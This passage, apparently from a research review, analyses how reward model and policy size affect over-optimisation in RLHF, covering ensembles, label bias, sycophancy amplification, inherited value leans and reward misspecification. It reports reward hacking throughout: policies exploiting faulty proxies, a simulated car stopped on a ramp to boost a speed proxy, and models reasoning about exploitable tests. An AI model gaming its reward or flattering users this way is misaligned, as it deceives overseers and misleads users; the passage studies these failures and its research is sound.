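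Parameter count is also a crude measure of what a reward model can do. Wang and colleagues compared proxies built on Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (1 billion). After training on 20,000 comparisons, the Qwen proxy agreed with the gold labels on 86.6% of held-out pairs and the Llama proxy on 79.7%. They had to cut the Qwen proxy's training data to 3,000 comparisons to bring it down to the Llama proxy's level. The extra 0.7 billion parameters may explain part of the difference, but the two models also had different pretraining. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by using a single model series.

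### A limit set by the number of comparisons

Aouad and colleagues approached data from the theoretical side. The full version of their limit on the gain in gold reward is

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

with $K$ and $M$ as before. The new symbols are $\sigma$, the standard deviation of gold reward among possible answers, and $p$, the chance that any given answer in the overall pool suits the prompt at hand.

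The proof has two parts, one for each term inside the minimum. The first part limits how much the policy can gain. A policy restricted to $K$ nats can make good answers more likely only by a limited amount, and if rewards are normally distributed, it can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. At 2 nats, this limit is two standard deviations, even for a policy with perfect knowledge of the gold reward.

The second limit comes from the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. In this model every answer's reward is independent of the others, so the comparisons give no information about answers outside the set, and the expected reward from choosing one of those is no higher than average. The best choice is therefore the top answer among those $2pM$, and the highest of $m$ normal draws exceeds the average by at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$.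 The lower of the two limits applies.

This limit doesn't depend on the size of the reward model. It applies to every possible way of using the comparisons, so in the theoretical model, a larger reward model can get closer to the limit but can't raise it. Real reward models do better than the independence assumption allows, because they start from pretrained language models and can judge answers that nobody compared. Aouad and colleagues treat $p$ as a rough stand-in for how well preference data carries over between prompts. Perhaps a larger reward model acts like a higher $p$, though they didn't test this.

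Even then the gain would be modest. Since $p$ and $M$ enter only as a product, ten times better generalisation has the same effect as ten times the data. If $pM$ rises from 3,000 to 30,000, the data ceiling rises from 4.17 to 4.69 standard deviations, about 12%.

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter Llama-based reward model as the gold model. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 300 pairs per prompt. The proxies, also based on Qwen3, were trained on between 600 and 300,000 of these pairs. Under best-of-n, the formula's $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 98.9% of the variation in peak gold reward for the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy and 97.2% for the 4-billion one. It fit statistically significantly better than plain $\log M$ at these two sizes, but not at 0.6 billion. The fits got slightly worse when the researchers added noise that reversed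 a third of the labels.

They increased $M$ by adding prompts, always with 300 pairs each, so the trend doesn't separate the effect of more comparisons from the effect of more varied prompts. They fitted each proxy size separately to check the data law, and did not propose a law for proxy size.

More importantly, they used exponential tilting instead of training a policy with reinforcement learning. This method takes 8,192 answers from the initial policy and gives more weight to those with high proxy scores. It imitates the ideal result of training with a KL penalty, but it can only reweight answers the initial policy has already written, so its KL distance cannot exceed $\log 8192$, or about 9 nats. PPO runs can go past 100 nats and produce answers that would almost never appear among those 8,192. Extremal failures seem most likely at such distances, so the good fits are weak evidence about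 heavy reinforcement learning.

### Several reward models in place of a larger one

A larger reward model needs a larger pretrained model to start from, which can be expensive. Coste and colleagues tried a cheaper route, an ensemble, meaning several copies of one pretrained model that they fine-tuned on identical data with different random seeds. They combined five copies in three ways:

- the average of the five scores
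- the lowest of the five scores
- the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the five

The last two are conservative, because one copy that wildly overrates an answer can't carry it to victory.

Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and their reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. To imitate disagreement among human annotators, they also ran every experiment with 25% of the labels deliberately wrong. With these noisy labels, they reproduced Gao and colleagues' trend that larger reward models give higher gold reward under best-of-n. They used the noisy labels for this because over-optimisation was otherwise hard to see up to n = 12,500, the largest value they tested.

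With 44-million-parameter reward models, ensembles raised the final best-of-n gold reward over single models by about 30% when the labels were clean and about 75% when they were noisy. The two conservative rules showed no over-optimisation, but the plain average still over-optimised with noisy labels. Under PPO, the conservative rules needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to stop gold reward from declining. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which reduced the policy's gold reward considerably.

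The ensemble still helped when the reward models were larger. The table shows how often answers obtained through selection or training with the disagreement penalty beat those obtained with a single reward model of the same size, with 25% label noise and the gold model as judge.

| Reward model size | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 61.3% | 59.0% |
| 44 million | 58.2% | 63.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 73.8% | 63.1% |

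The advantage under best-of-n was biggest at the largest size. This may be because large reward models can memorise wrong labels, but models trained with different seeds make different mistakes, which cancel out. The plain average, at 72.3%, did almost as well at that size, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. Coste and colleagues also ran PPO for twice as long with the 1.3-billion-parameter reward models, because the policy moved more slowly when trained against them. Comparing at a fixed number of steps would have made large reward models look safer than they were.

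Copies of one pretrained model share its faults, so Wang and colleagues combined reward models from different families, taking the lower score from a Qwen proxy and a Llama proxy. Outside judges preferred the tuned policy to the initial one 61.4% of the time, compared with 66.6% for a policy tuned against the Qwen proxy alone, and answers grew to 728 tokens. With only two members and two training runs, this result isn't decisive against mixed ensembles, but it does show that taking the lowest score doesn't always improve the policy.

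### Accuracy is a poor warning sign

Developers usually compare reward models by accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the better answer gets the higher score. If accuracy predicted over-optimisation well, they could pick the most accurate reward model without considering its size.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, checked this with 14 public reward models on mathematics problems. They drew up to 1,024 answers per problem, fitted the best-of-n formula to both the gold and the proxy scores, and summarised the gap in one number:

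$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x)-g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

Here $f$ is the gold curve, $g$ is the proxy curve, $x$ is the square root of KL distance and $k$ is the end of the range. The paper calls $\gamma$ the degree of over-optimisation, although it measures the gap between the curves and can be large even if gold reward never falls.

They then built 16 versions of an accuracy test and measured how much of the variation in $\gamma$ each one explained, which ranged from about 1% to 94%. The worst version followed the mathematics part of RewardBench, a popular benchmark, and compared a correct solution written by a person with a wrong one from an early version of GPT-4. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens, while machine-written solutions averaged 407, so a reward model could pass by preferring short answers. The best version used three correct and three incorrect answers from a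 variety of models, and a reward model got credit only if it scored every correct answer above every incorrect one.

A larger reward model's higher benchmark score may not predict how well it will hold up when a policy is optimised against it. Kim and colleagues' reward models had between 1.4 and 20 billion parameters, but they also differed in training data and design, so the results can't isolate the effect of size.

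*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that reward models with similar accuracy can lead to policies of different quality. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) shows theoretically that a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, but can do worse than a less accurate one in reinforcement learning. This is because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart they are. If the differences are tiny, the policy has little to learn from, even when the ranking is perfect.

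Wang and colleagues tuned the same Qwen policy against two proxy reward models, one Qwen and one Llama, each with 79.8% accuracy. At the end, 41% of the proxy gain in one case and 43% in the other had no matching gain in gold reward, so by that measure the two reward models were about equally flawed. But when asked about studies, laws and companies that don't exist, the policy tuned against the Qwen proxy invented details 97% of the time, compared with 17% for the policy tuned against the Llama proxy. The Llama-tuned policy had learned to avoid answering instead, and left 67% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, compared with 10% for the Qwen-tuned policy. A developer who tracked only accuracy and the reward gap would have missed both changes.

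### Does a larger proxy just resemble the gold model more?

Gao and colleagues' largest proxy was half the size of their gold model, and both came from the GPT-3 series. The larger proxies might have done better because they were more like the gold model. Some resemblance is intended, since the proxies learned from the gold model's labels, but resemblance from shared pretraining would be a problem. If both models make the same errors, a policy can exploit both at once, and gold reward will not fall even though a person reading the answers would see that they had got worse. Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not transfer to real preferences.

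In a replication, Coste and colleagues found the same size trend using proxies from the Pythia series and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model that had a different base and was trained on human preferences. The trend therefore does not depend on all the models coming from GPT-3. But the largest proxy was still the closest in size to the gold model, and models of similar size may make similar mistakes even when they come from different families.

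Wang and colleagues defined gold reward as the average of two reward models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama, and checked it against judges from other families. The Gemma judges agreed with it on about 86% of pairs. At n = 64, the share of proxy gain that gold reward failed to match fell from 42% with 5,000 training comparisons to 25% with 20,000 and 17% with 80,000. Reward model size was held fixed, so this improvement came from more data. Proxies also added a bonus of around 0.1 standard deviations to the scores of answers from their own family, under either gold model. The bonus was present before any optimisation and barely grew with n, so shared pretraining raised the initial gap but had little effect on its growth. However, this result concerns pretraining shared between proxy and policy, which is not the relationship the sceptic has in mind.

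Mathematics allows a more direct check on the gold reward model, because an answer is either right or wrong. Kim and colleagues computed $\gamma$ twice, once with a gold reward model and once with correctness. For their Llama policy, the share of variation that each accuracy test explained differed by at most 0.6 percentage points between the two versions. For the other policy, it differed by up to 11 points. A gold reward model can evidently be a decent substitute for correctness in mathematics, but it is much less certain whether that holds for advice or essays.

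None of these experiments varies the proxy's size within one model family while scoring the results against human judgments or verifiable answers. Until someone runs that experiment, the direction of the size trend is best treated as real, since two separate set-ups produced it, but its magnitude may be overstated. If shared blind spots matter, gold scores would understate the damage caused by the proxies that most resemble the gold model.

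## Faults in the preference data that a larger reward model learns

The gold labels in the last section's experiments were correct by definition, but human labellers can favour flattery. Larger reward models usually predict labels better, so they could make a policy more sycophantic even while gold reward improves.

### The argument, premise by premise

Write the reward that a model has learned for an answer as

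$$\hat r = r^* + b + e$$

Here $r^*$ is the intended reward, which reflects what people would endorse on careful thought. The label bias $b$ is the systematic difference between that and the preferences in the labels. The estimation error $e$ is whatever the model gets wrong about the labels themselves. The argument then runs:

1. Larger reward models have a smaller estimation error, given enough comparisons.
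2. Label bias doesn't shrink with model size, because training pushes the model to match the labels, bias included.
3. Small reward models miss part of the label bias, so their estimation error partly cancels it.
4. Tuning makes the policy do more of whatever the learned reward favours.

If all four premises hold, a policy tuned against a larger reward model learns more of the labelers' bias. Premise 1 fits the size trend that Gao and colleagues found, and premise 2 is close to true by definition. Premise 3 is much less certain. If small reward models exaggerate the bias instead of missing it, a larger one would reduce the side effect.

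Synthetic gold labels set $b$ to zero, so they cannot settle this. Gao and colleagues illustrate what such labels leave out with a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball when it wasn't. A reward model that matched those human judgments more exactly would have scored this behavior just as highly.

### How a gap in reward changes behaviour

Premise 4 has an exact form. Start from the ideal policy used in the derivation of DPO, now written as

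$$p_t(y) = \frac{p_0(y)\,e^{t\,r(y)}}{Z(t)}$$

where $p_0$ is the initial policy, $Z(t)$ is the rescaling term and $t = 1/\beta$ is the strength of tuning. Taking logs and differentiating gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log p_t(y) = r(y) - \frac{Z'(t)}{Z(t)} = r(y) - \mathbb{E}_t[r]$$

so an answer becomes likelier exactly when its reward beats the policy's current average. Now let $g(y)$ be 1 for answers that show some behaviour, such as agreeing with a mistaken user, and 0 for the rest. The behaviour's frequency is $G = \mathbb{E}_t[g]$, and it changes at the rate

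$$\frac{dG}{dt} = \sum_y p_t(y)\,g(y)\,\big(r(y) - \mathbb{E}_t[r]\big) = \mathrm{Cov}_t(g, r)$$

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove this identity in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* and base their account of sycophancy on it. For a yes-or-no behaviour, the covariance equals $G(1-G)$ times the difference in average reward, which is the average for answers that show the behaviour minus the average for those that don't.

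Suppose a user falsely claims that muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising, and the policy has four possible answers. The intended reward is 2 points for a clear correction and 0 for anything else, but labelers add 1 point to answers that agree with the user. The table gives the scores from three hypothetical reward models, followed by the resulting agreement rates.

| Answer | Initial probability | Fits the labels exactly | Misses the bonus | Misses half the quality |
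|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear correction | 10% | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Curt correction | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agreement with an invented reason | 20% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Agreement without a reason | 20% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Agreement rate at $t=0$ | | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Agreement rate at $t=1$ | | 47% | 24% | 58% |
| Agreement rate at $t=3$ | | 16% | 1% | 76% |

With the exact reward model, agreeing answers initially average 1 point and corrections average 0.33, so the covariance is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.67 = 0.16. Agreement rises until it peaks at about 47% near $t = 0.8$. It then falls because the clear correction has the highest score and eventually replaces the other answers. A fixed reward model can therefore produce a side effect that rises and then reverses.

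Reward model size enters only through $r$. Replacing a small reward model with an exact one raises agreement at $t=1$ from 24% to 47% if small reward models resemble the one that misses the bonus, but lowers it from 58% to 47% if they resemble the one that misses half the quality. The dispute over premise 3 is about which of these two columns better describes a small reward model.

Policy size affects the result through $p_0$. A larger policy might also agree 40% of the time, but give the clear correction 40% of the time and the curt one 20%. Under the exact reward model, its corrections would average 1.33 points, the covariance would be −0.08, and agreement would fall from the first step. The side effect would change direction even though the reward model and the starting rate of agreement are the same as before.

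The speed of change also depends on the factor $G(1-G)$. Given the same reward gap, a policy that starts at 2% agreement moves about a twelfth as fast as one that starts at 40%. In log-odds this factor drops out and the rate of change equals the gap, which is another reason to repeat a sycophancy analysis in log-odds.

There is a trap in comparing raw gaps between reward models. Doubling every score has the same effect as doubling $t$, so a reward model with widely spread scores will look more biased than it is. For a single prompt and a small dose, the change in frequency is approximately

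$$\sqrt{2}\;\rho\,\sqrt{G_0(1-G_0)}\;d$$

where $G_0$ is the starting frequency, $d$ is the square root of KL distance and $\rho$ is the correlation between behaviour and reward under the initial policy. The spread of the scores has cancelled, which makes $\rho$ a fairer number to compare across sizes.

### From biased labels to a sycophantic policy

The identity gives a rate of change at one moment. Shapira and colleagues' first theorem gives the total change at any tuning strength:

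$$\mathbb{E}_t[g] - \mathbb{E}_0[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_0\big(g,\, e^{t\,r}\big)}{Z(t)}$$

Agreement ends up above its starting level exactly when the covariance between agreement and $e^{tr}$ under the initial policy is positive. As $t$ grows, the exponential gives more weight to the few highest-scoring answers. Their second theorem replaces $e^{tr}$ with $r$, which is easier to measure. If the covariance between agreement and reward is positive on average across prompts, then sufficiently weak tuning increases agreement. How weak the tuning must be depends on the case. In the muscle example, agreement stays above 40% until $t$ reaches about 1.6, then drops below it.

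Both theorems assume that training reaches the ideal policy, which PPO only approximates. A parallel theorem for best-of-n doesn't need this assumption, because best-of-n actually reweights the initial policy's answers.

The reward gap in turn comes from the labels. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the labelers correctly and the reward model fits them perfectly, the average reward gap between agreeing and correcting answers equals the average log-odds with which labelers prefer the agreeing one. This average can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose nine tenths of the agreeing answers win 60% of their comparisons and the remaining tenth, which are awful, win 1%. Agreement then wins 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds is −0.09, so weak tuning would reduce agreement.

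For imperfect reward models, Shapira and colleagues prove a bound:

$$\text{reward gap} \;\ge\; B - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

$B$ is the labelers' average log-odds in favour of agreement, $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's average error in predicting their choice probabilities, and all those probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. With an average error of 2 percentage points and $\delta = 0.1$, the gap can fall short of the labelers' bias by at most 0.22 points. The same proof shows that the gap can exceed the bias by at most the same amount. Both limits hold whatever causes the error, including a reward model that is too small. A more accurate reward model therefore has a gap closer to the labelers' bias. The bound doesn't show whether a less accurate model's gap is above or below that bias, so it supports premises 1 and 2 but neither supports nor contradicts premise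 3.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement, using factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' test set in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate, then scored all 128 with the reward models. The answers written to support the user had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, a pattern they call positive reward tilt. Some of the tilt may reflect style, since the two sets of instructions could produce different tones and lengths, and the analysis does not control for either.

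They then split the prompts by the sign of the tilt and applied best-of-n to a different policy, one with no instructions to agree or correct. Sycophancy rose with n on the positive-tilt prompts and fell on the negative-tilt ones. Part of this result was guaranteed, because best-of-n selects the answers that the reward model scores highest. It is more informative that tilt measured on one model's staged answers predicted the drift in another model's ordinary ones. However, these results are averages over groups of prompts, and the theory is mainly about reinforcement learning. The evidence for reinforcement learning is a single comparison, in which a PPO-tuned version of the policy was more sycophantic than the supervised version across all the prompts.

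The reward models had about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and the share of prompts with positive tilt was similar for all three. This is weak evidence against a strong effect of size in either direction. But the models also differed in architecture and training data, which could hide a trend, and the share doesn't measure how large the tilt is.

As a remedy, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false claim. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising is

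$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{t}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{tr}$ over the initial policy's agreeing and correcting answers. In the muscle example at $t=1$ the penalty is 0.27 points, which holds agreement at 40%. Removing the whole 1-point bonus would have cut agreement to 24%, so the correction prevents amplification without undoing the bias. They have not tested it in training. It also needs a detector of agreement with false claims, and a policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

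### How biased are the labels?

All of this depends on labelers favouring unwarranted agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues have checked this in the most detail so far. They found a weak preference for agreement overall, but it varied widely between datasets. They broke the comparisons down by whether the user's claim was valid. The figures below are the more agreeable answer's wins minus its losses, as a share of all pairs.

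| Type of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 points | +14.2 points | +4.1 points |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 points | +19.6 points | +3.3 points |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 points | +23.4 points | −2.3 points |

In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions, agreement with an invalid moral claim did better than agreement with a valid factual one. In Community Alignment, which samples annotators from five countries, such agreement did slightly worse than disagreement. A reward model could therefore learn to flatter or to push back, depending on which dataset it is trained on.

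A reward model that can't distinguish valid claims from invalid ones will learn a single preference for agreement and apply it to both. A larger model that can distinguish them would learn to reward resisting invalid moral claims if trained on Community Alignment, and to give even more reward for endorsing them if trained on Chatbot Arena. This is a prediction, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained no models on these labels. Their figures are also win counts, not log-odds, so a positive margin doesn't guarantee a positive reward gap.

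Shapira and colleagues conjecture that bias is greater when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because a rater who holds a mistaken belief will tend to prefer the answer that agrees with it. The Chatbot Arena figure fits this conjecture, but the datasets differ in many other ways, so the fit is only suggestive.

### Changing the signal without changing the size

The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used in the sycophantic GPT-4o update also came from the people who wrote the prompts. OpenAI says the update shifted the balance between reward signals, and none of the causes it lists for the sycophancy involves model size.

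The covariance identity shows how such a shift can increase sycophancy. The covariance of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the covariances. In the muscle example, suppose the main signal is the reward model that misses the bonus, with a starting covariance of −0.08, and user feedback is the one that misses half the quality, with a starting covariance of +0.20. An 80:20 mix has a covariance of −0.024, and a 60:40 mix has a covariance of +0.032. A moderate change in weights therefore reverses the direction of drift, even though both reward models and the policy stay the same.

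OpenAI's pre-release tests with a small number of users also looked good. Those tests relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so they were likely to share the bias.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a similar controlled experiment. They tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy with a language model as judge, and varied only the judge's written grading criteria. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness or social harmony, one version of the criteria emphasised the value and the other emphasised its opposite. They picked these values because judges seemed likely to turn them into a preference for agreement. The two versions differed in inappropriate agreement by 0.34 percentage points at step 10, and the difference grew to 1.07 at step 250, 1.66 at step 500 and 2.95 at step 1,000.

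That is a side-effect curve with both model sizes fixed. It is still rising at the last step, so it does not show where it would level off. The effect is also modest for deliberately chosen values, and 20 randomly chosen values gave differences in both directions.

### Political lean and what reward models inherit

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) made an early direct comparison by size in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They trained Pythia reward models of 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to score true statements above false ones. They used four datasets of facts and repeated each run on five splits of the data. Then they had the models score 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. The left-leaning statements had the higher average score in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset,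 and the gap usually grew with model size.

Premise 3 probably does not explain this result, because the larger models do not seem to have learned a political bias from the labels. Fulay and colleagues found very little political content in the training data and removed what they found. They also tested whether wording could explain the lean, using a simple model that only counts short word sequences, and it reproduced the lean on only one of the four datasets. Some of the lean might not be bias, since it was strong on climate, where a model trained on scientific facts has reason to favour one side. The trend with model size is also based on average reward scores, whose spread may itself grow with size.

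Fulay and colleagues also tested three publicly available reward models trained on human preferences. All three leaned left, and the larger ones leaned further left, but they differed in training data and method as well as size.

They did not identify the source of the lean. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, later found a likely source in the pretrained models that reward models are built from. They trained reward models from Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion) with identical preference data and settings. Each model then scored one-word answers to questions such as "What is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama versions gave relatively higher ranks to words about individual achievement, and the Gemma versions to words about relationships. The pretrained models already showed the same difference.

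The gap was widest at the start of reward model training, then narrowed and levelled off about a third of the way through. The two families became close only after roughly 100,000 comparisons, and a third family, Qwen, still differed from both at that point.

An inherited lean like this is part of the estimation error $e$ because it departs from the labels, but it isn't random noise. Premise 1 assumed that a larger model would have less of this error. Christian and colleagues' results suggest that more data reduces the lean, but more parameters may not. When they compared chat models from the two families, treating the difference in their word probabilities as an implicit reward, the contrast between "Freedom" and "Love" appeared in all 21 pairings and almost always grew with size. That calculation involves no trained reward models, so it can't show whether the same preference data would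 correct a large reward model as well as a small one. But an inherited lean that grows with size could explain Fulay and colleagues' trend without involving the labels.

### Do small reward models miss the bias or exaggerate it?

The best available evidence on premise 3 concerns length. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 reward models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, using votes as labels. Voters somewhat preferred longer answers. The correlation between the reward models' choices and length tended to fall as models and training data grew, but it always stayed higher than the correlation for the voters' choices.

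Small reward models exaggerate the length bias in the preference labels, and larger ones exaggerate it less. This seems to be because length is an easy cue, while the exceptions take more capacity and data to learn. Early in training, a model picked the right answer 82% of the time when it was the longer of the two, but only 57% of the time when it was the shorter. Its accuracy then stayed about level when the right answer was longer and slowly improved when it was shorter.

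The 72-billion-parameter reward model also picked shorter answers than the 7-billion-parameter one when Wang, Lin and colleagues had each choose the best of 256 answers from a fixed 7-billion-parameter policy.

Larger reward models may also be better at telling polished but wrong answers from good ones, which would help against sycophancy. Wang, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter and 72-billion-parameter models on three other preference datasets, without the StackExchange stage. On a test that pairs good answers with well-written ones that are wrong or off-topic, the larger models were 4 to 6 percentage points more accurate, whichever dataset they were trained on. On one test of harmlessness, they were slightly worse for all three datasets.

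None of this measures agreement with a mistaken user, which may not follow the same pattern as length. Detecting that an answer echoes the user is fairly easy, and a small reward model could well rely too much on that cue. Recognising that the user is wrong takes knowledge, which favours larger models. But some of the bias in the labels may depend on distinctions that only a large model can make, such as which invalid moral claims voters like to see endorsed, and premise 3 could hold for that bias.

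An experiment with a known bias would help decide between the argument and the reply. Researchers could add a fixed bonus for agreement to a gold model's scores, use those scores to label comparisons, and train reward models of several sizes from one family on the same data. They could then score pairs of answers that differ only in whether they endorse a user's false claim. As the reward models get larger, their reward gap should approach the gap in the labels, from below if the argument is right and from above if the reply is right. Best-of-n sampling with a fixed policy would show how much of the difference carries over to behaviour. A second version, with a bonus only for certain kinds of false claim, would test whether a subtler bias reverses the trend.

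## Policy size and over-optimisation of the reward model

A reward model's faults do damage only if the policy writes the answers that the reward model overrates, so policy size could matter as much as reward model size. A larger policy might produce such answers sooner, because it can write more kinds of fluent answer and may learn more from each training step. If so, gold reward would peak after less optimisation in larger policies.

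A larger policy could also plausibly exploit the reward model less. If it can do the task well, it can raise its score that way, whereas a weak policy may have few ways to raise its score except by exploiting the reward model's errors.

### Abrupt failures in simulated traffic

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, gave early support to the guess that larger policies over-optimise a faulty reward more. They used reinforcement learning to train neural networks in four simulations: self-driving cars on a highway, a city's response to COVID, insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine faulty reward functions, some of which gave the right goals the wrong weights, while others measured a substitute for the goal. They varied the networks' parameter counts by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the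 simulation.

Larger networks tended to earn more proxy reward. In five of the nine cases they also earned less true reward, and in four of those five the drop was abrupt.

In one traffic task, the true goal was a short average commute and the proxy was a high average speed. Small networks slowed the highway traffic a little and merged a car into it. Above a certain size, the networks stopped the car on the ramp instead. Average speed rose because highway traffic no longer had to brake, but the car's passengers were stuck.

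Other kinds of capability had similar effects. With network size fixed, finer control over acceleration in the traffic task left the proxy reward about the same and lowered the true reward. More COVID testing, which gave the policy better information, also lowered the true reward slightly. But greater capability did no harm when the proxy happened to favour behaviour that also raised the true reward. In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and treated the game score as the true reward. Larger networks controlled the plane better, and both rewards went up.

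Parking the car looks like a change in the shape of the curve, because it is a different strategy rather than a stronger version of merging. But the plots show final reward against network size, not a separate curve against dose for each size. If every network eventually learned to park the car, and larger ones learned it earlier, the plots would show a cliff at the smallest network that switches before training ends, even though all the curves had the same shape. Ruling this out would require training the small networks for much longer.

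None of the four simulations used a language model. In the merging task, the network that Pan and colleagues treated as a trustworthy reference had only one hidden layer of four units. The proxy rewards were also deliberately wrong, whereas a learned reward model is usually fairly accurate on answers like those the initial policy writes. The results therefore show that greater capability can cause sudden failure, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens in preference tuning.

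The nearest parallels in language models come from coding, and their results conflict. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) observed that larger models trained against exploitable tests began to reason explicitly about the tests. *SpecBench* (2026) found that stronger coding agents had smaller gaps between their results on visible and held-out tests.

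### Two policies against the same reward model

Gao and colleagues tested the effect of policy size directly by optimising language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against a 12-million-parameter reward model, using both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. They got similar results when they repeated the reinforcement learning comparison with a 3-billion-parameter reward model.

The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less before its peak. However, both policies peaked at almost the same KL distance and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. Since the larger policy's KL distance grew more slowly, it would have taken more training steps to over-optimise.

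Gao and colleagues had expected the larger policy to peak substantially earlier, but it did not. The result is more striking because the larger policy had 500 times as many parameters as the 12-million-parameter reward model, while the smaller one had 100 times as many. If over-optimisation depended on how much larger the policy was than the reward model, the difference between these ratios should have affected when the policies peaked.

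Their tentative explanation is Bayesian. The ideal tuned policy from the previous section, $p_0(y)\,e^{t\,r(y)}/Z(t)$, has the form of Bayes' rule, with the initial policy as the prior and the reward term as the evidence. A larger policy may have a better prior, meaning a more accurate model of how people wrote the demonstrations. The evidence from the reward model, including its faults, is the same for both policies.

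This could leave the dose unchanged, as a simple case shows. If proxy scores under the initial policy are normally distributed, the earlier limit of $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ on the gain in gold reward also applies to the gain in proxy reward. The limit does not depend on the starting average, so a larger policy that starts higher but has the same spread of scores can gain exactly as much proxy reward at every KL distance.

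The KL distance at which gold reward peaks depends on how often the policy writes answers that exploit the reward model. Suppose one answer in 1,000 does so and gets the top score. Best-of-n then has a 63% chance of picking such an answer at n = 1,000, a KL distance of 5.9 nats. If a larger policy wrote such answers only once in 10,000 tries, best-of-n would need n = 10,000, or 8.2 nats, to reach the same chance. Gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL distance for Gao and colleagues' policies, which suggests that the two wrote such answers about equally often. This is an inference, because nobody counted the answers.

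Gao and colleagues call their comparison of two policy sizes a brief exploration and warn that it could easily miss a trend. They also think their models were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and that their scaling laws may not hold for models that can.

### Larger policies gain less

Larger policies also gained less from tuning in *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024), which covered a much higher size range, from 9 to 200 billion parameters. With a fixed 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on three reasoning benchmarks fell from 4.4% for the smallest policy to 1.9% for the largest.

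Hou and colleagues suspect that inaccurate reward models limit the large policies' gains. That may be right, but a large policy also starts with a better score, so fewer problems remain for it to learn to solve. The gains also don't show when over-optimisation begins. In the paper's longer runs, the reward kept rising while most reasoning scores improved quickly and then levelled off. The KL penalty produced similarly flat curves in some of the experiments described earlier, and such curves have no clear peak to compare between sizes.

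### When the policy is also the reward model

With direct methods such as DPO, larger policies tend to over-optimise less. Rafailov and colleagues tuned Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants, each with seven settings of $\beta$. The smallest model over-optimised almost at once, while the largest was less prone to it.

But in these methods, a bigger policy also means a bigger implicit reward model. Gao and colleagues found that a larger separate reward model delays the peak, while a larger policy leaves it about where it was. Together, these findings predict the pattern that Rafailov and colleagues saw, with the whole benefit coming from the reward model. The pattern is therefore weak evidence that large policies are safer in themselves.

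Their results on length fit this reading. For each model, they measured how well an answer's length alone predicted its implicit reward. Length explained much more of the variation in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the two larger ones. The small reward models trained on StackExchange votes, described in the previous section, similarly exaggerated the voters' preference for long answers.

Direct methods can also fail in a way that methods with a separate reward model do not. Suppose that the data contain one comparison in which answer A beats answer B and another in which B beats A, and that the initial policy considers A and B equally likely. The DPO loss is then at its minimum whenever the tuned policy gives A and B equal probability, whether that is 50% each or 1% each with the other 98% on an answer C that appears in no comparison. A separate reward model would give C a score, though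 possibly a bad one. Rafailov and colleagues showed probability shifting to answers like C in a toy model but did not test whether the shift shrinks as policies grow.

### Small policies and mathematics judges

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) compared two accounts of how quickly a policy learns to exploit a judge. The pace depends on the gap in ability between judge and policy in the first account, and on the judge alone in the second.

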